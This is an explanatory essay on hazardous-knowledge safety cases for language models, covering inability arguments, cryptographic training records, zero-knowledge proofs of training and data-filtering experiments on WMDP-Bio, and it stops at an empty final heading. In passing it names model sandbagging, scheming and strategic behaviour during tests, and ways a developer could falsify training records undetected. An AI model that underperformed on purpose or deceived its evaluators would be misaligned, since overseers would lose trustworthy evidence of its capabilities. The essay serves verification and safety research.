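# What weight data provenance evidence can carry in hazardous-knowledge safety cases

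## What is a hazardous-knowledge safety case, and where does training data enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Industries such as nuclear power, aviation and rail have relied on safety cases for decades, and since about 2024 AI researchers have been working out how to write them for large language models. Such a case may have to address hazardous knowledge, meaning facts and methods that would help someone do things like mount a biological attack or break into a power company's network. In a hazardous-knowledge safety case, the developer argues that a model does not make that kind of help available to people who lack it now.

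Language models learn most of what they know from text, so a developer could try to show that a model cannot help with dangerous tasks by proving that dangerous documents were kept out of its training data. Outsiders have had to take a developer's word for what went into a training run, but this is starting to change. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a cryptographic training record that lets an outsider check whether a given text was included or left out, and reports tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Evidence about which data went into a model, and how, is called provenance evidence. It can support an exclusion claim, which states that the developer used no document meeting a stated criterion. How much a reviewer may infer from such a claim about what the model can do depends on how safety cases work.

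### The parts of a safety case

In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance once meant following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that this made developers think about the safety of the whole system, and safety cases developed in response. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history and applies two features of the newer approach to AI. The developer has to argue for an outcome, such as "the risk is low enough", rather than just show that it followed the rules. Reviewers also treat the system as unsafe until they have a convincing argument that it is safe. "We filtered the training data" describes a procedure, so even if the developer can prove it, the safety case still needs an argument connecting the filtering to an outcome.

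*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses a notation in which a case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, with defeaters marked where they apply. The top claim, that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too broad to check directly, so the claims below it get more specific until a test result or a document can settle them. Arguments are the reasons for thinking that the lower claims together establish the upper one. Some split a claim into parts, on the assumption that the parts cover everything, and others replace a claim with one that is easier to test, on the assumption that the replacement is fair. Evidence supports the lowest claims and can include test scores, expert judgement and development logs. A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate a step in the case, for example that the testers picked tasks they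 already knew the model was bad at.

The developer writes the case, an independent party inside or outside the company reviews it, and a board or regulator decides what to do. In some industries, the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Buhl and colleagues also report a persistent criticism that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

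### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe; it might be able to, but control measures such as monitoring prevent it; it is able to, but reliably behaves well; or, for systems too complex for people to judge, credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first, the inability argument, requires that the model be too weak to be dangerous even if someone published it and removed every restriction. Refusals are therefore not evidence of inability, because a model that refuses to answer may still be able to give the answer. Later work does not always separate inability from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two examples of a single type of argument: that a system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies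 it, which is an inability claim, and that its training enforces refusals, which is not.

For example, the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues starts with a threat model that specifies who attacks, how, and what target. In their example, a "technical non-expert" (someone like a data analyst with little or no security knowledge) has up to $1,000 and several weeks to look for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure and try to exploit them. They want developers to start with the easiest scenarios of this sort, reasoning that a model too weak to enable those is unlikely to be a concern in other scenarios.

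The developer then sets a capability threshold. The model crosses it if its help brings the non-expert up to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. This is a coarse measure of uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of succeeding at a task compared with the other means they have.

The developer can't test this on a real power grid, so it needs proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that track the dangerous ability. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver searches for a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To interpret the scores, testers would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search to help.

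The model may be tested alone, with a person guiding it, or as an assistant to human volunteers in a trial. If its results stay below apprentice level in every set-up that fits the threat model, the developer can argue that it cannot raise a non-expert to that level, and so that this threat model is no cause for concern. Once the same holds for the other threat models, the developer concludes that the safety case covers conventional cyberattacks. Attacks of a kind nobody has seen yet cannot be tested for, so for these Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. Those measures are of little use for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

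Every link has defeaters. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, leaving the list of threat models incomplete. Testers may do too little to draw out the model's best performance (weak elicitation), or the model may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Small doubts about each link add up quickly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) analyses a fragment of a cyber inability case with seven components, all of which must hold, and treats them as independent. To be 95% confident in the whole, a reviewer would need to be 99.3% confident in each component (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). Barrett and colleagues suspect that this is very hard to reach for any component that involves a judgement about the future.

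### How the argument has fared since 2024

The people who set out the inability argument did not expect it to last. Clymer and colleagues rated dangerous-capability tests "strong" for both practicality and the confidence they could give, but "weak" for scalability, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Buhl and colleagues also expected developers to rely on inability arguments first and then move to other arguments as models crossed the thresholds.

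Few finished safety cases have appeared. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reported that, as of January 2025, AI companies had published sketches but no comprehensive safety case. That April, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), described two kinds of safety case against misuse. One argues from inability, using capability tests, and the other relies on stress tests of safeguards. The team wrote that removing a dangerous capability from a model entirely would be ideal but had so far proved technically elusive. In June, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that existing tests were not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

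A developer cannot write an inability case about a capability it cannot rule out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes 2025 release documents in which three developers raised concerns about their models' capabilities. Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach the company's critical level for helping novices within a few months.

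Outside reviewers have closely examined one published inability case, though it concerns a different danger. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They liked how explicit it was, but they could find no definition of "severe harm" and could not tell whether the system was the bare model or the model plus its tools, memory and surrounding software. They also found that one important premise, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, rested on little more than an intuitive analogy. Their counterexample was Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more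 than $460 million in 2012 through a single faulty code deployment, with no stealth involved. An argument from training data can also fail to specify the system, or rely on a premise that is plausible but poorly supported.

Claims of inability have become even harder to support for cyber capabilities. The British and American government testing bodies jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release with open weights in July 2026 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated network attack, TechInformed reported, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the open-weight model that had been the most capable in June and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged it able to attack small, weakly defended company systems autonomously once someone directs it and gives it initial access. Moonshot could perhaps still claim that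 the model cannot attack hardened targets, but it seems no longer able to claim that the model is too weak to pose a cyber risk worth worrying about. Work on biological and chemical cases remains largely theoretical. In March 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) still drew on theoretical sketches for a case study that combines weapons-related capabilities with deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model only appears to share its developer's aims.

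### The argument from what the model never read

The evidence that Goemans and colleagues list for their template is all about how the model performs, and none of it concerns the contents of the training data. Buhl and colleagues warn that future models may behave strategically during tests, and that safety cases may then need other support, such as evidence from the training process. Provenance evidence is attractive for this reason, because a model's behavior during a test cannot alter the record of what it was trained on.

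Text can reach a model at three points. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across hundreds of millions of documents or more and picks up most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter training on a narrower set of examples, and can be done by the developer or anyone else who has the weights. Retrieval gives the model text while it is in use, for instance from a web search, without changing the weights.

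With those terms in place, the rival to the test-based inability argument goes like this:

1. The developer kept the dangerous documents out of training.
2. A model that never trained on those documents lacks the dangerous knowledge.
3. A model that lacks the dangerous knowledge cannot give the dangerous help.
4. All of this stays true of the system that people actually use.

If all four premises hold, the system cannot give the dangerous help, which is an inability claim. O'Brien and colleagues set out to test a similar but weaker hypothesis, that an attacker will find it much harder to get harmful behaviour out of a model that never learned unsafe knowledge in pretraining. A safety case can use a claim that attacks take more effort, but that claim does not establish inability.

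The argument is weaker than it sounds because "knowledge" can mean several different things. With a recipe for cheese soufflé, the document is one page in one cookbook. The information is what the page conveys, such as folding the egg whites in gently and keeping the oven door shut. Thousands of other books contain it too, and a good cook could work much of it out from how eggs behave. Knowledge is what the cook can recall and use with the book closed. Capability is being able to get a soufflé to rise, or to talk a beginner through it. Memorising the page is neither sufficient nor necessary for that, since a cook can work with the book open. Uplift is how much better the beginner does with the cook's help than with the cookbooks and videos already available, and it may be close to zero even if the cook is very good.

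Suppose someone can prove that this cook never saw that page. The proof covers only that document. To conclude that the cook cannot help a beginner make a soufflé, we must also assume that the cook did not get the information elsewhere and could not work it out (premise 2), that nobody can make a soufflé without knowing it by heart (premise 3), and that the kitchen has no cookbook (premise 4). Even a cook who can make the soufflé may not be much help to someone who owns the book, so a finding of capability does not establish uplift. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, similarly distinguishes capability from real-world harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and whether anything filters the output.

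Provenance evidence bears directly on only premise 1. Suppose two developers exclude the same documents and prove it equally well, but one trains a small model on children's stories and the other trains a very large model on all the permitted science there is. Premise 1 is equally secure for both, but premise 2 is far more secure for the first. Or suppose one developer releases the same model in two ways, once behind an interface with no tools and once as open weights that anyone can retrain. The training record is the same for both releases, but premise 4 is a different claim for each.

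A proof also can't fully establish Premise 1, because "dangerous" is a judgement. A proof needs an exclusion test, which is a rule such as a list of file fingerprints, a keyword list or a classifier's cut-off score. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, used a keyword list, in some cases followed by a trained classifier. A developer can prove only that no document meeting the test went into the training data. Biologists and security experts have to judge whether the test picks out the right documents.

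Support for premises 2 and 3 has to come from experiments on models, and the results are encouraging but patchy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that filtering training data is effective against some unwanted capabilities and seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. It also notes that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to the capabilities that emerge.

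Clymer and colleagues considered the idea in a 2024 appendix on erasing dangerous facts by filtering or later "unlearning". They classed it as a control measure and gave it almost the opposite ratings to capability tests. They rated its maximum strength weak to moderate, because many harmful strategies do not depend on any specific fact, and said developers would have to combine it with other arguments. But they rated its scalability strong, because some strategies are impossible without particular facts, however capable the system is otherwise. That is the best reason to take the argument seriously now that test-based inability claims are failing. The argument applies where a dangerous task depends on a fact that the system lacks and cannot later obtain.

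Premise 4 concerns whether the knowledge stays missing. In the cyber template, the inability claim must hold in any "realistic setting", which Goemans and colleagues define to include typical enhancements such as fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model plan and use tools), and resources such as internet access. A training record ends when the developer stops training, but users can add all of these afterwards.

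## What does a verified exclusion claim prove?

To verify an exclusion claim, a reviewer has to check a dataset, a computation, a file of weights and a filter. No single kind of evidence covers all four, so it helps to write the claim out first.

### The claim, written out

Call the declared set of training documents D and the exclusion test T. A document fails T if it matches the rule for exclusion. Training starts from weights θ₀ and consists of n updates. In each update, the declared procedure f takes the current weights θᵢ, a batch of text dᵢ and an optimizer state sᵢ (running averages that the training algorithm carries from one update to the next), and computes the next weights and state:

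(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

The exclusion claim is that every batch came from D, that the released weights are θₙ, and that no document in D fails T.

The developer publishes a commitment to D, f and θ₀ at the start so that it cannot change them afterwards. The commitment must reveal nothing about the content, and nobody must be able to open it later to different content (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). For a large dataset, the developer can use a Merkle tree, which hashes each document into a short fingerprint, then repeatedly hashes the fingerprints together in pairs until a single value is left. Publishing that value commits the developer to every document in the set, and the developer can later show that one document belongs to the set without revealing the others.

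The reviewer then needs to know that D is complete, which means it contains the text from every stage of training, including fine-tuning examples and any text that people rated to shape the model's behaviour. If a developer commits only to its pretraining data, its proof applies to the model as it was before fine-tuning, not to the model it released.

The reviewer also needs to know that the developer ran f on D and on nothing else. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) faced this problem in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, which proposes a public trust that would license training data to AI companies. A company could train on its own scraped data before training on the trust's data, and the second stage would show no sign of this. They therefore wanted a statistical test that the weights were random when training on the trust's data began.

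A company could also train the model further after the check and release the result. For an open-weight model, anyone can compare the released file with the verified one. If the company rents its computers, their owner could make the comparison before the model goes live. But Chan and colleagues concede that there seems to be little a verifier can do if nobody outside the company can see the weights.

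Finally, someone has to run T on the text that the model was trained on. Developers clean web pages, cut them up and convert them into tokens (the word fragments that models process), and T may have covered only the original pages. Balan and colleagues found that existing pipelines could not fully verify this extraction and preparation stage, and they knew of no pipeline that was verifiable from end to end. Proofs about the filter and the training don't prove an exclusion claim unless evidence also links the filtered pages to the training batches.

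A developer that manages all of this has established what *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls computational integrity, meaning that the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. This does not establish that the program and input were the right ones, which for an exclusion claim depends mostly on T.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A reviewer could check everything by retraining the model from the data and code, but that would cost as much as the original run, and few companies would hand over the data. Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way to avoid both problems. They let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

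Garg, Goel and colleagues formulated the version for machine learning in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). *ZKBoost* (2026) gives a three-part definition. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof. Any developer that produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the training algorithm yields the model. The proof reveals nothing about the dataset or the model beyond the commitments.

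This definition does not cover what the dataset contains. To make an exclusion claim, the developer has to add T to the statement it proves. This can take fairly little computation if T is a list of exact documents. A sparse Merkle tree reserves a fixed slot for every possible document, so an empty slot shows that the document is absent. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) uses such trees to prove that a clinical study included or left out a particular patient's data, without disclosing the records. If T is a classifier, the proof has to cover running it on every document, and there may be hundreds of millions.

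Proving the training itself takes more computation. Garg and colleagues noted that general-purpose proof systems would take impractically long. *zkDL* (2023) introduced a proof system specialised for deep learning, which Liu and Sharma report takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites another system that takes about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards.

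The largest models for which anyone has proved a training step have 13 billion parameters, and those proofs cover only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one LoRA update on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip, about a thousand times as long as the update itself. The proof must account for every intermediate value in the calculation, so proving one update of a 7-billion-parameter model means allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one at a time. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

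Fine-tuning is therefore where a developer could use these proofs now. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proves a released model came from a public starting model, by a declared program, on a committed dataset. The commitment includes a manifest of sources, licences and preprocessing steps, along with quotas for how much of each kind of data the program may use. A quota of zero would amount to an exclusion claim that depends on the manifest's labels being right. Proving takes 17 to 31 seconds per update, and checking the final certificate takes less than a fifth of a second, though Xia and colleagues note that the paper does not report the model's size. Because the proof begins at the public starting model, it does not cover anything that model had already learned.

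Some researchers prove properties of the trained model rather than the training process. In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) prove that the model is close to the mathematically best one, which works only for simpler kinds of model. They point out that a developer can run the right algorithm and still bias the model by picking a convenient random seed. An exclusion claim should therefore fix the seed as part of f. Liang and colleagues prove how well a committed model scores on text that an auditor picks after the commitment. They estimate that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes, however long the training took. Their proof could make capability tests more trustworthy, but it can't support an exclusion claim, because it doesn't cover the training data.

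In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove pretraining at full scale. The developer would commit to intermediate results as it trains, while an independent device records traffic between the machines. An auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would prove only those. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The proposal is still a design with thirteen open problems, and they expect a proof of concept to take about three years. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which many developers now build and which use only part of their weights for each token.

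The plan does provide for claims about data content, but they differ in form from an exclusion claim. The auditor would open a random sample of the committed documents, run a public classifier on them inside the proof, and conclude that the flagged share of the whole dataset is below some limit. A sample can't show that the share is zero. Suppose the classifier flags nothing in a sample of one million documents from a dataset of 400 million. Hoeffding's inequality, the general-purpose statistical bound that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest, still allows a flagged share of up to 0.12% at 95% confidence, or about 490,000 documents. A bound suited to rare events lowers this to about 1,200. A developer who wants to claim that there are none has to run T on the whole dataset.

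### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for speed. Their system records every update but reruns only a few, chosen at random.

1. The record opens with fingerprints of θ₀, of the starting optimizer state and of the compiled program that carries out f.
2. For each update, the software records fingerprints of the batch, of the weights and optimizer state before the update, and of the weights and state after it.
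3. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it and a signature from a key that the software uses once and then retires. Changing an old entry would break the chain from there on.
4. Once the software has recorded the result of an update, it computes a random-looking number from the entries, and this number decides whether to replay the update. The developer can't know in advance which updates are safe to falsify.
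5. In a replay, the software runs f again on the same inputs. It compares the weight fingerprint, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the recorded results.
6. When the developer releases a model, the verifier computes its weight fingerprint and looks for it in the record.

Fingerprinting billions of weights at every update would normally be too slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow random matrix and hashes the much smaller product, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. Some changes to the weights don't change the sketch. But if the narrow matrix has l columns, such a change must alter more than l weights in every row it affects, so a cheat can't avoid detection by adjusting only one or two weights.

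The system was tested on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, with 1% of updates replayed. On a 2-billion-parameter model spread over two chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected secret additions, removals and swaps of training text at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model. An older statistical method, used for comparison, could not reliably detect additions, which matter most for an exclusion claim.

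However, a verified claim still requires a good deal of trust. The recording and replaying happen on the developer's machines, inside a program that Liu and Sharma scrambled so that the developer can't easily read or alter it. They assume that the developer cannot forge what this program does, copy its code or change it unnoticed. A zero-knowledge virtual machine would remove that assumption, and their formal proof allows for one, but the fast version they tested doesn't use it. As a trial attack, they gave the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to produce a false record, and it failed. They say they have not had a full professional audit. Eight hours of one AI agent's work is thin evidence that the program would withstand a company with a commercial reason to cheat and its own security team.

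The forbidden documents could also be hidden in the update program f, even if the batches contain none of them. The system therefore measures the compiled program and limits its size.

Verifying exclusion also requires more access than verifying inclusion. Liu and Sharma distinguish a verifier who has the training data from one who has only the final weights. In the weights-only setting, the system can defend against undeclared data, but the verifier also needs the training data to check that a sample was left out. The likely reason is that the record contains a hash of every short window of tokens, so someone who holds a passage can search for it. A match proves that the passage was included, but a failed search shows only that this exact string of tokens is absent, because a copy with a few words changed would produce different hashes. If T is a keyword list or a classifier, the hashes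 are no use, because T has to be run on the text itself.

Developers of commercial models are unlikely to publish their training data, so in practice an exclusion claim based on this method would come from an inspector with privileged access. Everyone else would have to trust the inspector.

### How much can slip past the replay?

If the system replays each update with probability 0.01, and every replay of a false update exposes it, the chance of catching a developer who falsifies k updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. For example, the system would catch a developer who falsified 100 updates about 63% of the time, and one who falsified 500 about 99% of the time. The formula suits undeclared documents reasonably well, because training on them would normally change the optimizer state, which a replay compares in full.

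These figures also assume that the developer gets one try. A developer that makes 100 false updates escapes detection 37% of the time, so if it could secretly abandon a run and start again, it would need about three attempts on average. Liu and Sharma have the verifier register each attempt and treat an abandoned run as a failure. A safety case that cites a training record should therefore list every attempt, including crashed ones.

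But the reviewer cares about documents, and the formula counts updates. Liu and Sharma spread the false text evenly over the run in their tests, which is the easiest case to catch because it makes many updates false. A large training run may process 4 million tokens in one update. At 2,000 tokens each, 40,000 documents would fit into 20 updates, and replaying 1% of all updates would have only about an 18% chance of catching at least one of those 20. Replaying 10% would raise the chance to about 88%, but would mean repeating a tenth of the training. The 1% rate may be acceptable for research models, but it seems too low for a safety case about weapons knowledge.

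The theorem behind the system also gives a weaker guarantee than the simple formula. It doesn't rule out a cheat that alters a few weights in a way the sketch can't detect, which the replay would catch only if it checked one of those weights among billions. Changes that small seem unlikely to teach a model much biology. A more serious gap is that the theorem accounts for the number of false updates but doesn't limit how far each can move the weights, so a single very large one would have only about a 1% chance of being replayed. The record can optionally include the model's output scores during training, and a reviewer would do well to insist on them because they should make a sudden jump easier to see.

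### A true claim with 400 hazardous documents in it

Suppose that the developer is honest and the cryptography is perfect. The developer starts with 400 million documents, of which 40,000 are hazardous, and removes everything that fails T. If T catches 99% of the hazardous documents, 400 of them remain in D. The exclusion claim is still true, because all 400 pass T.

The claim would be just as true of a worse filter. If T caught half of the hazardous documents, 20,000 would remain, and if T passed every document, all 40,000 would. The developer could prove the claim equally well in each case, and a reviewer who saw only the proof could not tell the cases apart. The reviewer can learn how much hazardous text is left only by studying T.

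The 400 missed documents are also not a random 1%, because a classifier tends to miss documents that differ from its training examples, such as old scans, text in other languages, or a dangerous detail in the middle of an otherwise unremarkable thesis. If all the documents on one technique share an unusual vocabulary, T could miss every one of them and still score 99% overall. A reviewer should therefore ask for a separate miss rate for each subject that matters to the threat model. Only experiments on filtered models can settle how much a model learns from a few hundred leftover documents.

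### Paraphrases, earlier weights and teacher models

Information can also get into the weights without any document on the specialists' list entering D. The most familiar way is paraphrase. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that cryptographic checks need exact matches, so a small change of wording gives a passage a completely different hash even if the meaning is the same. If T is a list of hashes, a summary, translation or lightly edited copy of a listed document will pass. A classifier can recognise some of these, but then the claim rests on the classifier's judgement instead of an exact match. Exact-match tests are the easiest to prove things about, but they are also the easiest to get around, even by accident, because people quote and summarise important papers all over the web.

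A clean training record also proves little if the starting weights already contain the knowledge. A developer can save money by continuing from an earlier model. Liu and Sharma want their system to work for fine-tuning, so they make no claim about the starting weights. They assume that the verifier has these weights and could see by inspection if the developer had hidden a lot of information in them. This assumption is reasonable for random starting weights, which a statistical test can recognise, but very strong for a trained model, because no known form of inspection can list the knowledge in a model with billions of parameters. The developer would also have to supply an exclusion claim for the earlier model and for any model before that, back to a random start. If one of these models comes from another company that kept no records, the claim covers only what was learned after that model.

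Teacher models raise a similar problem. Developers now train many models partly on text generated by another model, the teacher. In 2023, Chan and colleagues cited work showing that synthetic data provides a significant part of the benefit of human-written pretraining data. Suppose the teacher was trained on the excluded documents and the student wasn't. The teacher's text is in D, so T can check it, but that text may restate the same facts in new words or scatter them over thousands of harmless-looking answers.

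Sometimes there is no text to check. In distillation, the student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, and in some kinds of reinforcement learning a model grades the student's answers. A test designed for documents cannot check these probabilities or grades. To cover them, an exclusion claim has to count them as training data and identify the model that produced them. The reviewer can then ask for the teacher's own training record, which will usually be unavailable if the teacher is a commercial model.

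A developer acting in good faith could filter its web data, start from a popular open-weight model, add synthetic textbooks, and truthfully report that no document failed the test.

### Checking a test that has to stay secret

Because so much depends on T, a reviewer will want to examine it, but this may not be possible in public. Someone who wants to misuse dangerous papers could use a list of the ones specialists consider most dangerous to choose what to read. Publishing only the hashes gives limited protection, because anyone who has a document can hash it and check whether it is on the list.

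The simplest arrangement is to show T to a few people with security clearance, perhaps at a government laboratory, and let them judge it. The developer publishes a commitment to T, so others can at least confirm that the approved test is the one in the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already put a hash of the data filter into the developer's opening commitment, though they assume the filter is public.

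Evaluators could measure how often T misses hazardous documents by testing it on ones its makers never saw. If T catches all of 300 such documents, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of documents of that kind (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05). Establishing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 documents, and there may not be that many on a narrow technical subject.

Verifying an exclusion claim is harder when an agency won't show the developer its list and the developer won't show the agency its data, because the two still have to be compared. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes examining evidence on computers cut off from any network, using random samples of records that the developer committed to beforehand, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they become good enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI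 Development* (2025) suggests letting a trusted AI system read the sensitive material and report only a harmless conclusion. It estimated that this was one to four years away and warned that such models would first have to become harder to manipulate. An AI reader could get through far more text than a team of cleared specialists. But D may contain text written to mislead an AI reader, so the reviewers would have to test the reader as well as T.

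Even a one-word answer reveals something about the list. If the developer can submit a series of slightly different datasets and see which fail, it can gradually work out what is on the list, so the agency would have to limit the number of checks.

In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer commits to its model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so it can't prepare for them. The same order would work for data. The developer filters with a test it knows, commits to D, and trains. The agency then searches D for the documents on its secret list and reports how many it found. If the list has 5,000 documents that were all in the developer's raw data, and 50 are still in D, the filter missed 1% of the listed documents. This gives the reviewer an estimate of the leftover material that doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of its own filter. The estimate covers only the kind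 of document that specialists already know about, so the search won't find an obscure document that escaped both the filter and the specialists.

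## How much hazardous knowledge does exclusion remove in controlled experiments?

Premise 2 is that a model lacks the dangerous knowledge if it never trained on the dangerous documents. The best evidence for it comes from training two models that differ only in their data. One trains on everything, and the other trains only on what passes the exclusion test. Both then take the same closed-book test, answering from memory. If the filtered model does worse, the missing documents are almost certainly the reason. A comparison with another developer's model would be much weaker evidence, because the two models would also differ in size, design and training.

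Few experiments of this kind exist, partly because training each matched comparison model is expensive. Those that do exist measure proxy knowledge, harmless facts that stand in for hazardous ones.

### Filtering a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and exam-style questions.

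The exclusion test used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model picked out from about 15,000 papers containing proxy knowledge. The "strong" filter discards any document that contains at least two of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. A gentler two-stage filter passes the documents that the keyword list catches to a small classifier and discards only those that the classifier also flags, which removed about 5% of the final mixture. Models trained on filtered data saw some permitted text more than once, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

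The test questions came from WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Specialists wrote its 1,273 four-option questions on subjects such as dual-use virology. O'Brien and colleagues posed some of the questions as multiple choice and some in a fill-in format, where the model doesn't see the options.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Two-stage filter throughout |
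|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 44.9% | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

Random guessing would score 25% on each of the first three tests. Both filters therefore lowered the fill-in score to about guessing level, and general ability hardly changed.

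The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as difficulties with filtering. Cost looks manageable here, since the two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Errors are a bigger concern. On a test set that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents with proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any. The strong filter must therefore have removed a lot of ordinary biology too, and the model's low proxy scores could come partly from missing that background. But the two-stage filter puts much of the harmless material back and lowers the proxy scores almost as far, so most of the drop probably comes from removing the proxy documents.

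O'Brien and colleagues expect exclusion to work for precise facts that only a small share of documents contain, but not for general habits of behaviour. They examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. It resisted attempts to make it comply with harmful requests only slightly better than its unfiltered counterpart in some tests, and clearly worse in others. Filtering results can support a safety case's claims about a model's knowledge, but they are poor evidence about how it will behave.

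All the scores in the table are for unmodified models answering from memory. The team tested fine-tuning and open-book answers separately.

### Why the question format matters

The strongly filtered model scores no better than chance when the answer options are hidden, but ten points above chance when they are shown. It isn't obvious which result better measures its knowledge.

People can answer many WMDP-Bio questions without knowing any biology. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original benchmark, more than the unfiltered model scored on the multiple-choice test in the table. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models only the answer options, without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. The team then dropped the 405 questions that all three answered correctly and used the other 868 as its multiple-choice test. The strongly filtered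 model scored 49% on the dropped questions and about 35% on the rest.

Dropping those questions can't have removed every clue, because a question that only two of the three models guessed is still in the test. Some of the remaining ten points probably come from test-taking skill. The fill-in format prevents most of these shortcuts. The testers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation of the question, adjust for length, and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model can't compare the options or rule out implausible ones.

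But the fill-in score probably understates what the model knows. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list, and a model with similar partial knowledge could help a user who has narrowed a problem down to two options. A reviewer should ask for both scores, because a safety case that quotes only the fill-in result may make the model look more ignorant than it is.

The filtered model might also have done badly because the filter removed practice questions along with the facts. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 additional multiple-choice examples, after removing any that contained a term on the keyword list. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed at about ten, which is good evidence that the filtered model lacks facts rather than practice.

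The team also trained filtered models on biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false, expecting this to lower the scores further. The scores often went up. False papers shouldn't teach correct answers, so the team suspects that familiarity with the vocabulary helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If so, a change of a few points on such a test may have little to do with knowledge.

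### What a 33% reduction leaves

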